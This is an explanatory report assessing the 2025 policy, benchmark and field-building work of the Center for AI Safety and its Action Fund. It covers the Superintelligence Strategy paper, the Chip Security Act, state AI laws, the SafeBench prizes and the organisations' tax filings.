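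This answer is good for some of the tests and weaker for others. The Remote Labor Index showed that models with excellent exam scores still failed more than 97% of ordinary freelance jobs in late 2025, which overseers could not have learned from the exams. The virology test concerns a specific danger. Another hard academic exam adds less, because scores on capability benchmarks are already so closely correlated. The argument also assumes that somebody in charge of oversight uses the results. For HarmBench, CAIS could point to two government institutes that had done so before a model's release. A similar example from 2025 would strengthen its case more than another benchmark would.

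## Checking the policy and field-building work of 2025

For 2025, CAIS also committed to working with the new Trump administration, publishing a white paper on compute governance, and continuing to support people interested in AI safety. The policy work is the easiest to trace because the Center for AI Safety Action Fund dates its public statements. The Fund's website lists five news posts for 2025, though it includes only what the Fund chose to publicise.

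### "Superintelligence Strategy" and the AI Action Plan

The earliest of the five posts, on 6 March, was a statement on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI). Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country would see a rival's attempt to build it as a threat to its survival, because the rival might either dominate everyone else or lose control of the system. The country would therefore sabotage the project, with cyberattacks at first and perhaps eventually with missile strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none gains much from rushing recklessly to build superintelligence. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It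 also recommends keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and strengthening American industry. Critics object that a rival's progress in AI, unlike a nuclear strike, is hard to see from outside, so a government might attack too early or notice too late. To address this, the paper recommends better spying, clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, and eventually inspections. These would make mistakes less likely, but a breakthrough in software could still go unnoticed because it needs no new buildings.

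The Fund used the paper almost at once as the basis for its advice to the White House, which was asking the public what to put in its AI Action Plan. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*, posted on 18 March, has the same three parts as the strategy:

- Nonproliferation: stronger export controls on AI chips, a licensing system, and compulsory checks on where the chips are.
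- Deterrence: more intelligence on foreign AI projects, the ability to attack them through computer networks, and stronger reporting requirements for developers of the most advanced models.
- Competitiveness: more American chip factories, easier immigration for AI specialists, and secure supplies of drones and robots.

Only the reporting requirements resemble the safety rules for AI developers that the Fund had supported in California.

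The Fund also suggested that the AI Safety Institute might focus on enforcing export controls. This is surprising, because CAIS had counted the institute's funding and its use of HarmBench among the successes of 2024. The Fund's undated *Action Fund Policy Priorities* gives the institute a different job, leading an international network of similar bodies. Perhaps the Fund hoped a role in export controls would make the institute more attractive to the new administration, but its post doesn't explain the suggestion.

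The White House published the plan on 23 July. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60*, the plan included location verification for AI chips and stricter enforcement of export controls, both of which the Fund had requested. It also proposed that the government evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks. But it called for exporting American chips, models and software to every country willing to join an American alliance, and CAIS worried that this would spread dangerous capabilities.

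The overlap is weak evidence that the Fund influenced the plan, because the White House had received more than 10,000 responses and other groups also wanted location verification. A statement from an official crediting the Fund would be better evidence.

CAIS reported on the plan in its newsletter without mentioning the Fund's submission. It called the safety policies "a great step in the right direction", but criticised the plan's hostility to state AI laws and its assumption that America must dominate AI or lose its benefits. In March, the Fund had used language closer to the administration's, writing that the US had to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology". Someone who read only the newsletter would not have known how much the Fund's advice emphasised winning, though it is possible to want an American lead and still think a race is dangerous.

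In late April the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also joined a coalition, led by a Republican and a Democratic senator, that aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030. The Fund's *Joining the ASAP Coalition* promises support for "bold, responsible investments" in AI and computing but describes no specific project. Membership may have given the Fund useful contacts in the Senate, but by itself it is a very small output.

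### The Chip Security Act

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's most sustained public effort of 2025 was supporting the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would make companies verify the location of advanced AI chips to stop smuggling. The Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from September, cites an estimate that 140,000 such chips, worth $5–7 billion, were smuggled into China in 2024.

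The bill leaves the method open. Companies could inspect data centres from time to time, which would suit those with no internet connection, or they could use "ping-based" verification, in which a server in a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer.

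The Fund argued that this would help American exporters too. Without verification, officials have to choose between broad export limits, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and looser rules that smugglers can exploit. If officials knew where the chips were, they could approve more sales.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had said that it wanted no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its products. In December, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responded that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", citing a clause that bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring them. That clause would stop officials from demanding a kill switch but would not by itself stop a company from adding one, so it is weaker than a ban.

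The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had stronger evidence that location verification is feasible. The Center for AI Safety reported in issue #67 that Nvidia had announced its own technology for it, although a company may still object to being legally required to do what it offers voluntarily. The 2025 campaign produced public arguments, but Congress had still not passed the bill when the Fund formally endorsed it in March 2026.

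### State laws and the "low yield" verdict

The Fund had helped to sponsor SB 1047, so one might expect it to have been active in the state fights of 2025. The two important bills were SB 53, Scott Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047 in California, and New York's RAISE Act, which would make AI companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Congress also considered a proposal to ban state AI laws for ten years. Its supporters later cut the period to five years and limited the ban to states that wanted federal broadband money, but senators from both parties defeated it, as the Center for AI Safety recounted in issue #66.

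The newsletter reported on all of this. The Center for AI Safety's site map lists a June issue on the RAISE Act, a July issue on the Senate's removal of the ban, and a September issue on the California bill. None of the Fund's five posts has a title about these measures, but the Fund could still have signed a joint letter or talked to legislators without posting about it.

Lobbying records could fill part of the gap. The Fund has registered as a federal lobbying organisation, so it must report every quarter which issues and bills it lobbied on. Those reports could show whether it worked against the proposed ban on state laws. They would not cover SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because they include only lobbying of the federal government.

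The Center for AI Safety came closest to self-criticism in December 2025 in Issue #67, where it called the year one of "high effort and low yield". It wrote that major bills had used up time, resources and political capital, but governors had vetoed them or legislatures had passed weaker versions. It added that the public battles had hardened the opposition of the AI industry and the White House.

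This is a judgment on state legislation in general, not an admission that CAIS or the Fund had failed. It still matters to anyone assessing the Fund, which describes its purpose as promoting policy "at the federal and state levels". If CAIS believed that state bills were achieving little and provoking hostility, the Fund would have a good reason to concentrate on chips and Congress. Neither organisation has publicly given that as the reason.

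The verdict was also a little early, because Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided on the RAISE Act when #67 came out. CAIS thought she might veto it, but she signed it a few days later, after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amended law keeps both requirements for large developers, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, but lowers the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

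In California, Newsom had already signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 also requires safety plans and incident reports, but not the yearly outside audits that SB 1047 would have required. Both laws fit CAIS's description of bills passed "in diluted form", but "low yield" seems harsh for a year in which two of the most important states for AI adopted safety rules for the largest developers. How much the laws accomplish will depend on enforcement and on the federal campaign against state AI laws.

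### Support for researchers and students

SafeBench, the competition for new safety benchmarks, finished on schedule. CAIS had planned to announce the winners on 25 April 2025 and reported the results in that month's final newsletter, *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. According to the newsletter, nearly a hundred entries competed for $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences. Three of the eight winners received $50,000 each, and the other five shared the remaining $100,000. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark measured safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to evaluate the results.

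One of the top prizes went to AgentDojo, a test of how well AI agents do their work while resisting attacks. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition* explains that the company developed it with the Swiss university ETH Zurich, released it in 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS that year. AgentDojo was therefore already public and attracting interest before it won. The competition may have encouraged other teams to build something new, but finding out how many would require asking the entrants what they would have done without it.

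There is much less information about the compute cluster. The 2024 review reported 350 users and 77 new papers, but no matching figures for 2025 have turned up. The cluster was running in February 2025, since sample computer output in the Center for AI Safety's user guide, *Getting Started*, is dated 25 February. The center's *Compute Cluster* describes 256 Nvidia A100 chips and a team that helps researchers use them. In June 2026 the center's website menu still listed the cluster.

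The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* states that it is not accepting applications "at this time" and that places are mainly for professors because capacity is limited. The form is undated, so the pause may not have been in 2025. The cluster could also be full and closed to new applicants while existing users continue to produce papers. It would be better to ask CAIS for the missing figures than to assume that the work stopped.

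CAIS launched AI Frontiers, a website for expert commentary on AI, in April 2025. In December it was still recommending the site and its own AI safety course. Neither December issue gives the site's readership, the number of people who took the course in 2025, or the number of newsletter subscribers, so these issues do not show whether the site reached people the newsletter had missed.

CAIS probably published the white paper on compute governance, though under a title that is easy to overlook. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper by Aidan O'Gara and colleagues, discusses how chips could help verify where and how companies train AI models. It draws on an interdisciplinary workshop, and several of its authors specialize in hardware security. These details closely match the August 2024 workshop. CAIS could have settled whether this was the promised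 paper with a sentence in a year-end review.

### What the tax filings add

Most American charities above a certain size must file Form 990, a public yearly tax return that includes income, spending and the pay of senior staff. CAIS and the Action Fund are separate organisations, so each files its own. The Fund's most recent available return covers 2024, and Siviq, a website with data on nonprofits, reproduces its contents.

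| Action Fund | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Spending | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $579,731 | $1,762,122 |

The Fund only started in 2023, which explains much of the growth. In 2024 it spent $501,237 on outside lobbyists and $476,914 on legal services, and it had four employees. Hendrycks was its unpaid president, and the board had two voting members. The Fund began 2025 with enough money for about nine months at its 2024 spending rate, so it probably wasn't silent on state bills because it had run out of money.

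Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a page in another nonprofit database, lists CAIS's own 2024 revenue as $10.2 million and its operating budget as $7.2 million. The revenue figure comes from a summary written by ChatGPT, so it needs checking against the tax return. If both figures are right, CAIS took in about $3 million more than it spent. That surplus is relevant to someone deciding whether to answer its year-end appeal, although it may include grants intended for later years.

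A return can also show what a single programme cost. According to the programme descriptions in CAIS's return for 2023, which Impala reproduces, the compute cluster cost $2.8 million that year and supported 63 research projects, or about $44,000 per project. Field-building cost another $1.2 million. The reader who asked about cost-effectiveness on the Effective Altruism Forum could have begun with these figures.

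But charities write these descriptions themselves, and they can be as selective as a newsletter. CAIS's return for 2023 lists 291 students trained in machine learning safety, while its review of that year reports about 100 course participants. The higher figure may include people who began the course but did not finish, or studied the material another way. Anyone comparing 2023 with 2025 would need to know which count CAIS was using.

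Form 990 does not show whether lobbying changed any votes or whether a course affected anyone's career. The public copy of the Fund's return also omits its donors' names. Some of CAIS's donors are easier to identify because foundations list their grants in their own returns. For 2025, Impala lists the DW Gore Family Foundation, Good Ventures and Founders Pledge among CAIS's donors.

The returns also arrive late. The Fund signed its 2024 return on 17 November 2025. On the same schedule, its 2025 return would be due in mid-November 2026, and databases can take months to add new filings.
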